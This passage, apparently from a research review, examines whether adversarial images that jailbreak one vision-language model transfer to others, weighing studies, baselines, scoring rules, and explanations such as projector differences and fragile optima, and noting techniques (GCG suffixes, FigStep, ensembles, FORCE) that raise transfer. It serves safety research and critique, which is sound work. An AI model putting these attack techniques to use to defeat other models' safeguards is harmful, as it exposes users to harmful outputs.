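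In work on copyright, though, images optimized in the ordinary way rarely transferred even to fine-tuned copies of the same model. Developers of open VLMs can try to recognize stolen copies by optimizing a harmless-looking picture that makes the model, and ideally its descendants, answer an odd question with a fixed phrase. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, made such pictures on LLaVA 1.5 and tried them on copies fine-tuned on six datasets. Ordinary optimization produced pictures that worked 2% of the time when fine-tuning had updated all the weights that weren't frozen, and 3% when it had trained only a small add-on. Adding random noise to the weights during optimization raised these rates to 16% and 22%. The best results, 52% and 55%, came from changing the picture at each step to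 make the phrase more likely while changing the weights to make it less likely.

The 2% and 3% for ordinary pictures are far below the 41–71% that ordinary jailbreak images reached on copies of Qwen2-VL with a frozen vision backbone. The limit on distortion can't explain the gap, since the jailbreak images still reached 41–43% under the same limit. The difference in goals may explain it, because the copy would otherwise never say a fixed phrase such as "ICLR Conference", whereas chatbots commonly begin by agreeing to a request. The base models and the fine-tuning data also differ, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

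Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, repeated the ordinary attack on more kinds of model copies, including some that other people had published. Even quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision without any new training, stopped many of the images from working.

| Copy | Ordinary pictures that still worked, LLaVA 1.5 | Ordinary pictures that still worked, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
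| Quantized to 8 bits | 64% | 81% |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 31% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned (six copies of each model) | 0–7% | 3–51% |

The images worked 5% of the time on GUI-Actor, a copy of Qwen2.5-VL that Microsoft fine-tuned to operate graphical interfaces. Zhao and colleagues also retested the method that adjusts the model's weights to resist the image. Its success rate on the four LLaVA fine-tuning datasets that both studies used averaged 35% in their tests, compared with 49% in the original paper. Its success rate was zero on LlavaMix, a published copy retrained on a large set of instructions.

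Optimizing against shifting weights helps an image transfer between models derived from the same base model, though how much it helps varies widely between those models. It does not make the image transfer to models built on a different base. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that their images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation from the base model's developer. An attacker targeting a private model would therefore need to know the exact version it was built on.

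## Do other studies agree, and why did some report transfer?

Several other teams tested ordinary optimized images and compared the results with a no-attack baseline. They found little or no transfer, as Schaeffer and colleagues did. The clearest contrary claim is in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which reported success rates of up to 59% on models that the images were not optimized on. The paper included no baseline, and it counted some answers as successes even though they gave little harmful help.

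### The test on early-fusion models

Rando and colleagues optimized their images on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, then tried them on Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same family, and LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based VLM built on Llama 3. Each target received the same 80 harmful requests.

| Attack, optimized on Chameleon-7B | ASR on Chameleon-30B | ASR on LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.8% |
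| Six images | 0.0% for all six | 10.0% for all six |
| Three text suffixes | 2.5–6.3% | 7.5–41.3% |

The rise from 8.8% to 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6 comes from one extra answer out of 80. Optimizing a separate image for each request, which should be easier than finding one image for all of them, gave the same rates.

The researchers optimized the text suffixes on the same Chameleon model with GCG, and the best one raised LLaVA's rate by 32.5 percentage points. The test could therefore detect transfer, which makes the images' failure to transfer more convincing.

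The test is still narrow, with one surrogate, two targets and no ensembles. Chameleon-30B refused 98.8% of the requests with no attack, and Rando and colleagues describe the Chameleon models as overly safe because they often refuse harmless instructions. A floor effect could therefore hide partial transfer to Chameleon-30B. The other target, LLaVA-1.6, differs from Chameleon in almost every part. Two early-fusion models from different developers would have been a more informative pair, but Chameleon was the only open early-fusion family at the time.

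The 72.5% success rate on unseen requests may also not hold with Chameleon's real tokenizer, because the researchers measured it with their smooth approximation of that tokenizer. In a separate experiment with one image per request, they switched the approximation off, and the success rate of images made in the same way fell from 70.0% to 0.0% on the model they were optimized on. If an image can't jailbreak Chameleon-7B through its real tokenizer, we learn little about transfer from its failure on Chameleon-30B.

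Images made with another approximation, which predicts a probability for each possible token, lost less effectiveness with the real tokenizer, where their success rate fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. Those images also failed on both targets, and they are the better evidence that Schaeffer and colleagues' finding extends to early-fusion models.

### Earlier tests on adapter-based models

Two attacks from 2023 had already transferred poorly. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues optimized images against two VLMs at once, but the images failed to work on other VLMs, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. The images were optimized for goals other than jailbreaking. Luke Bailey and Scott Emmons, two of the paper's four authors, later worked on the 2024 study, so the two results are not fully independent.

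*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, by Qi, Huang and colleagues, found that its adversarial images made other VLMs write more toxic text. Schaeffer and colleagues count this as partial transfer, because a model can become more toxic without giving useful answers to harmful requests.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, tested both attacks on the same 1,445 harmful questions, with the open VLM MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate. They also tried FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the picture as text and uses no surrogate or gradients. A separate safety model, Llama Guard, classified the answers as harmful or not.

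| Model | No attack | Qi and colleagues' attack | Bailey and colleagues' attack | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (surrogate) | 9.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Fuyu | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 34.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 14.5% |
| CogVLM | 7.0% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4V | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Both optimized images more than tripled the rate of harmful answers on the surrogate, MiniGPT-4. Across the four open targets, the average rate was 9.0% with no attack and 8.7% with either image. The largest gain, 2.7 points on CogVLM, is about 39 more harmful answers out of 1,445, a small effect that may be real. FigStep raised the rate on every open target by 8 to 26 points, so these models were vulnerable to image attacks even though the images optimized on MiniGPT-4 did not raise their average rate.

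Chen and colleagues attribute the complete failure on GPT-4V to the wording of the requests. Both optimized attacks leave the harmful question in plain text, where the model can recognize it and refuse.

### Older attacks on newer models

More recently, Cui and colleagues ran older attacks on six open VLMs, including several from 2025, as baselines for their own method. The most useful results come from UMK, which optimizes an image and a text suffix together. The surrogate was Qwen2-VL, and the table covers 315 requests from the SafeBench set.

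| Model | No attack | UMK |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 18.41% | 97.78% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86% | 0.63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.29% | 15.24% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 80.32% | 20.63% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.37% | 12.70% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.03% | 50.79% |
| Average of the five targets | 40.57% | 20.00% |

UMK jailbroke its surrogate on nearly every request, but it halved the average jailbreak rate on the other models compared with no attack. It also lowered their average on two further sets of requests, from 6.0% to 5.2% on AdvBench and from 35.1% to 21.8% on MM-SafetyBench. Among commercial models, the rate rose only on GPT-4.1-nano, from 26% to 38%. Judging by the percentages, this test used only about 50 requests, so the rise could be due to chance. The rate stayed at 24% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 16% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

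Researchers who propose a new attack have some incentive to make older ones look weak, but the 97.78% on the surrogate shows that Cui and colleagues ran UMK competently there. Their run of the attack by Qi and colleagues can't test transfer, because the image didn't work even on the surrogate, where it lowered the rate from 18.41% to 0.95%.

It may seem odd that an attack could make a model safer. But a model gives a harmful answer only if it doesn't refuse and then goes on to write something harmful:

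ASR = (share of requests not refused) × (share of those answers that are harmful)

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, build an attack around this distinction, because a model that stops refusing may still write something harmless or irrelevant. ASR is the share of requests the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are harmful, and an attack can lower either one. Suppose a target refuses 60% of requests and answers the rest harmfully, for an ASR of 0.4 × 1.0 = 40%. With an attack image, it refuses only 50%, but just 40% of its answers are harmful because the rest discuss the strange pattern in the picture. Its ASR falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

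An odd image or suffix might also prompt extra refusals. In the test by Rando and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6 refused 85% of requests with no attack and 88–91% with the images, but the difference was only a few requests. Cui and colleagues don't report how much of the drop came from refusals rather than poor answers. The judge they used doesn't count vague, very short or harmless answers, so either could explain the drop.

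The drop also depends on how often the target complied without an attack. LLaVA 1.6 answered four-fifths of the SafeBench requests without one, so a distracting input could disrupt many harmful answers. On AdvBench, where most of the targets already refused nearly everything, UMK lowered the average by less than one point.

### The claim of strong transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues list 18 earlier papers on attacking VLMs with images, and mark four as reporting transfer. Two of the four had goals other than jailbreaking, since Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) made models produce chosen text and Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) made them misidentify pictures. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied both misidentification and jailbreaks. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from grouping different attacks together. That doesn't explain the transfer reported by Niu and colleagues, who studied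 jailbreaks and used AdvBench, one of the request sets that Schaeffer and colleagues used.

Niu and colleagues optimized an image on 25 harmful requests against three versions of MiniGPT-4 with different language backbones. They then tried it on four other VLMs with 100 new requests, and sorted the successes into three types:

- harmful content that directly answers the request
- text that partly addresses the request and partly describes harmful content in the image
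- a repetition or rewording of the request, with less information

| Target model | One image, direct harmful answers only | One image, all three types | Two images combined, all three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 55% | 55% | 59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 18% | 41% | 59% |
| InstructBLIP | 2% | 24% | 33% |
| LLaVA | 25% | 25% | 28% |

The rates in the paper's introduction come from the last column, which combines two images optimized from different random starts. A request apparently counted as a success if either image worked, as in Zou and colleagues' tests of their suffixes. With a single image, and only direct harmful answers counted, the rate drops from 59% to 18% on MiniGPT-v2 and from 33% to 2% on InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP uses the same type of vision backbone as MiniGPT-4, so its 2% rate agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a shared vision backbone is not enough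 for transfer.

### How scoring rules can produce transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues are not sure why their results differ from those of Niu and colleagues, but offer five possible explanations. Two concern what counts as a successful jailbreak. They say Niu and colleagues count any answer that doesn't begin with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry", even if it is nonsense. They also object to Niu and colleagues' three types of success, because an answer that only rewords a harmful request doesn't help anyone.

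A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a target model receives 100 harmful requests, first without an image and then with an image optimized on another model.

| What the target writes | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 70 | 40 |
| Useful harmful help | 20 | 20 |
| The request reworded, with nothing added | 5 | 15 |
| Nonsense or unrelated text | 5 | 25 |

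Three scoring rules give three different results for the same answers.

| What counts as a success | Without the image | With the image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything except a refusal | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Any relevant answer | 25% | 35% | +10 points |
| Useful harmful help | 20% | 20% | none |

The image made the target refuse much less often, but a person seeking harmful help would have gained nothing. A study that used the loosest rule and left out the baseline would report a 60% transfer success rate.

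A rule can also be too strict. For example, Wang and colleagues required a set phrase from fine-tuned copies of Qwen2-VL, which excludes harmful answers that begin with other words.

Niu and colleagues may not have used the loosest rule. They write that an answer irrelevant to the request counts as a failure, which would exclude nonsense and contradicts the description by Schaeffer and colleagues. Their code may differ from the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues say that some papers in this field misreport their methods in ways that only the code reveals, but they don't say whether this is one of them. Niu and colleagues also don't explain how they sorted answers into the three types.

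The objection to the types themselves is better supported, because the paper defines them openly. It matters a great deal for InstructBLIP, where nearly all the successes were of the two weaker types, but not for mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA, whose successes were all direct harmful answers by the researchers' own count.

### The missing baseline and the other explanations

The most serious problem is that Niu and colleagues don't report how often the four target models answered the same requests without the optimized image. Their attack success rate of about 25% on LLaVA is close to the baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues found across their own VLMs, including LLaVA 1.5. Cui and colleagues later measured a similar rate without an attack, 21.35%, for a version of LLaVA 1.6 on AdvBench. The image may therefore have had no effect on LLaVA.

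Schaeffer and colleagues also checked an example that Niu and colleagues had published to illustrate transfer, in which LLaVA was given an image and asked for a fake news article about a political candidate. LLaVA wrote a story about an unnamed candidate who was accused of financial wrongdoing and denied everything. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the same request without the image, LLaVA wrote an almost identical story. This shows that Niu and colleagues had not checked whether the image was responsible for the example they chose, though a single example can't show that all the reported successes would have happened without the image.

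Sampling noise may also explain some of the reported transfer. Many of the differences that Niu and colleagues report are around 5 points, well within the 10-point noise of the 2024 study. This undermines their claim that adding surrogates improves transfer. When they added the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 to the two Vicuna versions, the rates on the four targets rose by 6, 1, 7 and 1 points. With 100 requests, a 7-point difference is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. But noise alone can't explain a rate of 55% unless the baseline was already high.

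The last explanation, from Schaeffer and colleagues, is that Niu and colleagues started with harmful pictures, such as a grenade, and paired them with related requests, such as one about making a bomb. A model that merely described the picture could then be counted as a successful jailbreak.

Again, though, Niu and colleagues describe starting from a plain gray image in the kind of attack used for the transfer test. They describe using the harmful photographs in a separate experiment, which added a faint pattern to existing pictures. Yet they also report that 16% of InstructBLIP's answers in the transfer test partly described harmful image content. An image that began as plain gray seems unlikely to have led to that, so it is unclear which pictures they used.

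The five explanations account well for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, but less well for mPLUG-Owl2. If mPLUG-Owl2's baseline were 25%, the typical figure in the 2024 study, a 55% success rate would be a gain of 30 points, far more than noise. But its baseline could be much higher, since some VLMs answer most of the harmful requests in certain test sets without a jailbreak. Neither paper reports the baseline, so the image may really have transferred to this one model.

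### Later tests of the same attack

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reran the attack in a comparison of six attacks on VLMs. It used 200 requests, and GPT-4 and the HarmBench classifier judged the responses for harmful content. The attack started from random noise and used two versions of MiniGPT-4 plus MiniGPT-v2 as surrogates, a slightly different ensemble from the original. The table shows rates from the HarmBench classifier on four models outside that ensemble.

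| Attack | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA 1.6 | Qwen-VL | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | 57.0% | 30.5% | 11.0% | 43.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, small changes to a picture | 58.5% | 33.5% | 13.0% | 38.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, no limit on changes | 48.5% | 33.5% | 9.0% | 45.5% |
| AttackVLM | 62.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 27.0% |

These numbers seem to support Niu and colleagues. A judge that doesn't count mere non-refusals as successes still scores their image at 57% on LLaVA 1.5 and 43% on InstructBLIP, so loose scoring can't fully explain the reported transfer. But the comparison, like the original paper, doesn't report how the models behave without an attack.

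The pattern in the table suggests that the models would have answered many of the harmful requests without an attack. Rates differ far more between target models than between attacks. Every attack scores around 50–60% on LLaVA 1.5 and around 10% on Qwen-VL. AttackVLM doesn't depend on transfer, because it improves the image by repeatedly querying the target model, yet it does no better overall than images optimized on other models. The image made with the attack of Niu and colleagues also did about as well on LLaVA 1.5 as on its two MiniGPT-4 surrogates, where it scored 51% and 60%. Either it transferred almost perfectly to LLaVA 1.5 and hardly at all to Qwen-VL, or the rates mostly reflect how readily each model answers harmful requests anyway. The results of Chen and colleagues support the second explanation, since LLaVA 1.5 had the highest baseline of their open models and Qwen-VL-Chat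 the lowest.

Niu and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly to the criticism. Niu also co-wrote a later paper, *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking via Multimodal-LLM Jailbreak* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2024, last revised in November 2025), which uses jailbreaks of VLMs as a step toward jailbreaking text-only models. Its abstract doesn't address the dispute. The most useful next test would be to run the original attack on mPLUG-Owl2 and ask the same 100 questions without the image, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

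## Why did the images fail to transfer?

Researchers have offered three main explanations. One is that an image has so many adjustable pixels that optimization can find a solution that works only on the surrogates. Another is that each VLM turns images into internal vectors in its own way, so vectors that jailbreak one model have a different effect in another. The third is that optimized images stop working after almost any change to the model. In all three, the image exploits something specific to the surrogates, but each implies a different problem for an attacker to fix.

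### Too many possible images

Schaeffer and colleagues support the explanation based on pixels with a count. A GCG suffix of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, can take about 10^100 forms. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has three color values per pixel, and each value has 256 settings:

256^(512 × 512 × 3) = 256^786,432 ≈ 10^1,900,000

(The paper rounds this to 10^2,000,000.)

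A made-up example shows why the difference could matter. Suppose only one image in 10^1,000 jailbreaks a given model, and success on one model is independent of success on another. Then one image in 10^8,000 jailbreaks all eight surrogates. That still leaves about 10^1,892,000 images, almost none of which would work on a ninth model. Now suppose one suffix in 10^20 jailbreaks a given model. If success were again independent, one suffix in 10^160 would work on all eight models, but there are only 10^100 suffixes, so we would expect none to work. An attacker who finds one that does has almost certainly found a weakness the models share.

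This would explain why eight surrogates took no longer to jailbreak than one. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that attackers probably need to constrain the image directly, because adding surrogates constrains it too little. Cui and colleagues likewise found that their image stopped transferring when they removed its constraints.

The huge number of possible images may not explain the failure, because attacks on image classifiers have many possible images too. Those attacks still transfer, at least when the attacker uses a good method. Classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who can change each color value by at most 12 steps out of 255 still has 25^150,528, or about 10^210,000, possible changes to choose from.

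Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) give similar evidence from image encoders in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They optimized one faint pattern to add to any picture, under the same 12-step limit. Their surrogates were CLIP-type encoders drawn from pools of 16, 32 or 64, and the optimization pushed each encoder's output for the altered picture away from its output for the original. The pattern fooled encoders outside the pool and made VLMs write wrong captions and give wrong answers about pictures. Larger pools made it more effective.

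So a huge number of possible images does not by itself prevent transfer, even to VLMs. But Huang and colleagues had an easier goal than jailbreaking, because any wrong caption counted as a success.

### The same function with different internals

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed the most developed explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Rylan Schaeffer, the paper's second author, led the 2024 study and came up with this hypothesis.

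One proposed explanation distinguishes data-space attacks, which change a model's input, from representation-space attacks, which change the vectors the model computes internally. On this account, data-space attacks can transfer because models trained on similar data learn to do similar things with the same input. Representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models also arrange their internal vectors in the same way. Image jailbreaks would fall in the second category, since the language backbone receives an image as a block of vectors rather than as words.

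They illustrate the distinction with two small networks. Network 1 turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and combines those numbers using readout weights w. Network 2 uses the same representation scrambled by an invertible matrix Q, with readout weights that undo the scrambling:

network 1: f(x) = w · φ(x)

network 2: g(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes x to x + d, both outputs become w · φ(x + d), so the attack transfers exactly.

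Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal representation:

network 1: w · φ(x) + w · δ

network 2: w · φ(x) + (Qᵀw) · δ = w · φ(x) + w · (Qδ)

The attack does the same harm to both models only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. This holds for every δ the attacker could pick only if Q preserves the readout direction, meaning that Qᵀw = w.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens otherwise. Let w = (1, 0). The most efficient attack of length 1 on network 1 is δ = (1, 0), which moves the output by 1. If Q rotates vectors by 60 degrees, the same δ moves network 2's output by cos 60° = 0.5. At 90 degrees the output doesn't change, and at 180 degrees it moves by −1, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

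In general, the transfer ratio (the harm to network 2 divided by the harm to network 1) is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the ratio is as likely to be negative as positive. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

√( 2 / (πH) )

Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use internal vectors of length 4,096. For H = 4,096 the average is about 0.0125. An attacker would typically need a change 80 times larger to do the same harm to network 2, and half the time it would push the output the wrong way. Large ratios are extremely rare:

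P( |ratio| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −(H − 1)t² / 2 )

With t = 0.1 this gives 2 exp(−20.475), or less than 3 in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues write that the size of the harm falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, H. This contradicts their own formula, in which the average falls as one over the square root of H, so quadrupling the dimensions halves it. The bound on the chance of a large ratio does fall exponentially.

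The example also extends to an ensemble of eight networks, each with its own random rotation. In 4,096 dimensions their eight readout directions are almost perpendicular, so a single δ can point partly along all of them and cause 1/√8, or about 35%, of the maximum harm to each network. The harm to a ninth network with an unrelated rotation would still be about 1% of the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern with their ensembles, and a few thousand dimensions are enough to produce it.

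Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. But the example shows that identical behavior doesn't guarantee that an internal attack will transfer. Experiments are needed to determine whether image jailbreaks are this kind of attack.

### Attacks on inputs and on internal vectors

Gupta and colleagues began with classifiers, where they could attack both the pixels and the internal vectors of the same networks. They trained ten copies of ResNet18, a small image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. They optimized a single change on one, three, five or seven of these networks, the surrogates, to make them classify 20 pictures of one class as another chosen class. When they changed the pixels, the attack worked about as well on the remaining networks as on the surrogates, or slightly worse. When they changed the vectors at an internal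 layer, it worked on the surrogates but mostly failed on the other networks. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much. Adding surrogates made no clear difference.

For language models, the researchers used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors, here 80, that an attacker places before a request and optimizes directly, without requiring them to match real words. An image supplies a similar kind of input to a language backbone. The researchers attacked eight language models, in three groups that each shared a vector length, and repeated each attack five times. The soft prompts rarely worked on any model but the one they were optimized on.

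The optimization was unstable, and many soft prompts were weak even on the model they were optimized on, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation. Transfer was also a harder test for soft prompts than for images, because Gupta and colleagues copied the soft prompts unchanged into a second model that assigns entirely different vectors to its words, while a VLM runs each image through a projector trained for its own language backbone.

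Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions during training, which gave them 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were built to attack.

The researchers compared the models' internal vectors for 100 ordinary texts using two measures. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the vectors for all 100 texts lie relative to one another, so rotating one model's whole set of vectors doesn't change the result.

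| Pairs of language models | Average cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one Llama model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some of the independent pairs therefore resemble the two networks in the example, with nearly the same internal layout in a different orientation. However, the CKA figures may overstate their similarity, because the formula in the paper leaves out the centering step. Without centering, two models can score highly just because the vectors within each model share a large common component.

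Two models seem to be similar enough for text jailbreaks to transfer if their representations match up to a rotation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models. For each pair of models, they measured how much the representations overlapped in which harmless prompts were most alike, which rotation doesn't affect. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs.

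Angell and colleagues then made three surrogates more like their targets by training them on the targets' replies to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks transferred better afterwards. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they changed the similarity directly. The version published at ICLR in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks using a persona transfer far more often than ones written in a cipher.

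### Text and images on the same VLMs

The most useful experiment by Gupta and colleagues used 16 Prismatic VLMs, from the same suite that had resisted transferred images in 2024. They optimized text suffixes with GCG against two VLMs at a time and tested them on the other 14, with no image in the input. Every pair produced a suffix that worked on at least some of the other models. Success rates on individual test models ranged from 0 to 100%, sometimes for the same suffix.

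These VLMs are therefore not generally resistant to transferred attacks. Two surrogates were enough for text, while eight had not been enough for images.

The suffixes worked best on targets with the same language backbone as the surrogates, and the 16 VLMs use only a few families of language model. Much of the transfer was therefore between fine-tuned versions of the same language model, which is easier than transfer between unrelated models. But images failed to transfer even in this easier case, so the contrast between text and images still holds.

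Gupta and colleagues next looked for the point where the VLMs diverge. They gave pairs of VLMs 100 small photographs and compared the models' vectors at several stages. Just after the projector, no pair had similar vectors by cosine similarity. By the last layer of the language backbone, VLMs with the same language backbone had become highly similar again. The researchers concluded that the projectors stop image jailbreaks from transferring. The 2024 failure on the two-stage model, whose projector was initialized differently, is consistent with this conclusion.

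To test the projector's role, researchers bypassed it. They took the vectors it produced for an image, optimized them directly against the language backbone, and inserted them into other VLMs. These attacks transferred. This result makes most sense if the targets had related language backbones, because soft prompts had failed to transfer between unrelated ones.

Someone who can only upload a picture can't use this attack, because they would have to find a picture that the target's own encoder and projector turn into the vectors, and finding one requires the target's weights. The experiment still helps locate the obstacle to transfer.

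### Pixels are a shared input too

Gupta and colleagues' explanation has a gap. By their own definition, an image jailbreak is a data-space attack, because every VLM accepts the same picture and the attacker changes nothing else. In their two-network example, such an attack would transfer perfectly. The example predicts failure only if one treats the language backbone as the whole model and the encoder and projector as a way to alter its internal vectors. They take this view explicitly, comparing image input to an implant in a human brain.

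The explanation doesn't need that step. The two networks in the example agree on every possible input, whereas developers train VLMs only on ordinary pictures. Two VLMs can describe a dog the same way but react differently to the strange patterns an attacker produces. This would also explain the attack by Huang and colleagues. Their pattern makes the encoder produce vectors for the wrong content, and every projector is trained to pass content on. A jailbreak, by contrast, may depend on vectors that ordinary pictures never produce, and nothing in training makes the projectors handle those vectors alike.

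Classifiers also train only on ordinary pictures, but pixel attacks do transfer between them. So the explanation holds only if projectors are less consistent with one another than separately trained classifiers are. Gupta and colleagues suggest that they are, but didn't measure it.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 version of the paper, argues in its abstract that text transfers because it enters through a shared, discrete tokenizer, while images pass through projectors that differ between models. Chameleon, an early-fusion model, has no projector and turns images into discrete tokens, yet Rando and colleagues' images did not transfer between its two sizes. If that result holds despite the possible floor effect, differences between projectors can't fully explain why images fail to transfer. Gupta and colleagues, who tested only adapter-based models, suppose that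 Chameleon models also represent images too differently from one another for jailbreaks to transfer.

### Fragile solutions

In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the images themselves. They optimized images to make LLaVA 1.5 begin its answer with an agreeing phrase, then measured how much disturbance the attack could withstand.

By Lin and colleagues' criterion, very small changes could break an attack. Shifting the pixel values by 0.03 in the most damaging direction raised the loss from almost zero to above 0.28, and changing the model's weights by 0.0002 was also enough. The criterion looks strict, because under their loss formula, a loss of 0.28 still gives the agreeing phrase a probability of e^(−0.28), or 76%. The attack is clearly weaker at that point, but it has failed only if they averaged the loss over the phrase's tokens.

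One proposed explanation is that the image lies in a sharp region of the loss. If the loss is pictured as a landscape, optimization moves the image downhill. A different model has a somewhat different landscape, so an image at the bottom of a narrow ravine in one may be partway up a slope in the other. An image on the floor of a wide valley is more likely to be low in both.

Lin and colleagues traced the sharpness to two sources. The first is the early layers of the language backbone. The researchers blended the attack's internal vectors with those of an ordinary picture, one layer at a time. At layer 31, the attack still worked when the blend was 40% ordinary content, but at layer 11 it worked only when the blend was less than 10% ordinary content.

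The other source is fine detail. Any image is a sum of patterns from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency), and the researchers removed these one frequency band at a time. Early in the optimization, the attack relied mostly on coarse patterns, as recognition of ordinary pictures does. By step 750, removing a single band of fine detail made the attack fail. Restricting the optimization to the finer half of the frequencies also produced a lower loss after 900 steps (0.081) than restricting it to the coarser half (0.363).

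Their method, FORCE, counters both tendencies. It favors images whose slightly altered versions also succeed, especially where those versions differ in the early layers, and it weakens fine detail whenever it matters more than coarser detail. If fragility is the main obstacle, images made this way should transfer much better.

### How much does correcting fragility help?

For their main results, Lin and colleagues made 100 different images on LLaVA 1.5, tried them on the target one after another, and counted a request as answered if any image worked. They also report a stricter test with a single image. The table covers 100 harmful requests from one benchmark, MaliciousInstruct.

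| Target model | Ordinary image, one try | FORCE, one try | Ordinary images, up to 100 tries | FORCE, up to 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 26% | 26% | 61% | 64% or 69% |
| InstructBLIP | 53% | 55% | 84% | 92% |
| Idefics3 | 36% | 42% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
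| GPT-5 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

(The paper gives both figures for LLaVA 1.6, in different places.)

Ordinary images reached 84% on InstructBLIP, but it is unclear how much of this was due to transfer, because Lin and colleagues report no baseline without an attack, and 100 tries can make a low baseline look high. If a model gave a harmful answer 1% of the time with any picture, and each try were independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The single-try rates avoid this problem but still need a baseline. For LLaVA 1.6, the single-try rate of 26% is not far above the 21% that Cui and colleagues measured without an attack on a different set of requests.

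Other results in the paper also leave it unclear whether the images caused the answers. When Lin and colleagues added random noise to their FORCE images, as strong as the attack was allowed to be, the rate on Idefics3 fell only from 64% to 62%. They present this as a sign of robustness, but one would also expect it if Idefics3 answered many of these requests whatever the picture. Among the examples from closed models, GPT-5's supposedly harmful answer is safety advice about cannabis products, and Claude's, on pest birds, recommends licensed professionals and mentions permits. Either model might have said the same with no attack.

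The comparison between FORCE and ordinary images is sounder, since both had the same number of tries on the same targets. The clearest gain is on AdvBench, where FORCE raised the attack success rate on LLaVA 1.6 from 35% to 44%. That is 45 more requests out of 520, too many to be explained by chance. Correcting fragility seems to help somewhat among models that are already fairly easy to jailbreak.

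It barely helped on closed models. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% there, but they averaged relative changes, so a rise from one answered request to two counts as 100%. Across the three closed models and three benchmarks, the number of requests answered rose from 37 to 49 out of 900 (4.1% to 5.4%), with up to 100 tries for each.

It is also uncertain whether FORCE's gains come from fixing the two faults Lin and colleagues identified. They also tried an older technique from work on classifiers, which randomly transforms the image during optimization. Its success rate was 92% on InstructBLIP, the same as FORCE's, 62% on Idefics3, compared with 64% for FORCE, and 9% on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 11%. With 100 requests, two-point differences are too small to separate the methods. Most of the gains may come from making the images more robust in general.

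### Which results separate the explanations?

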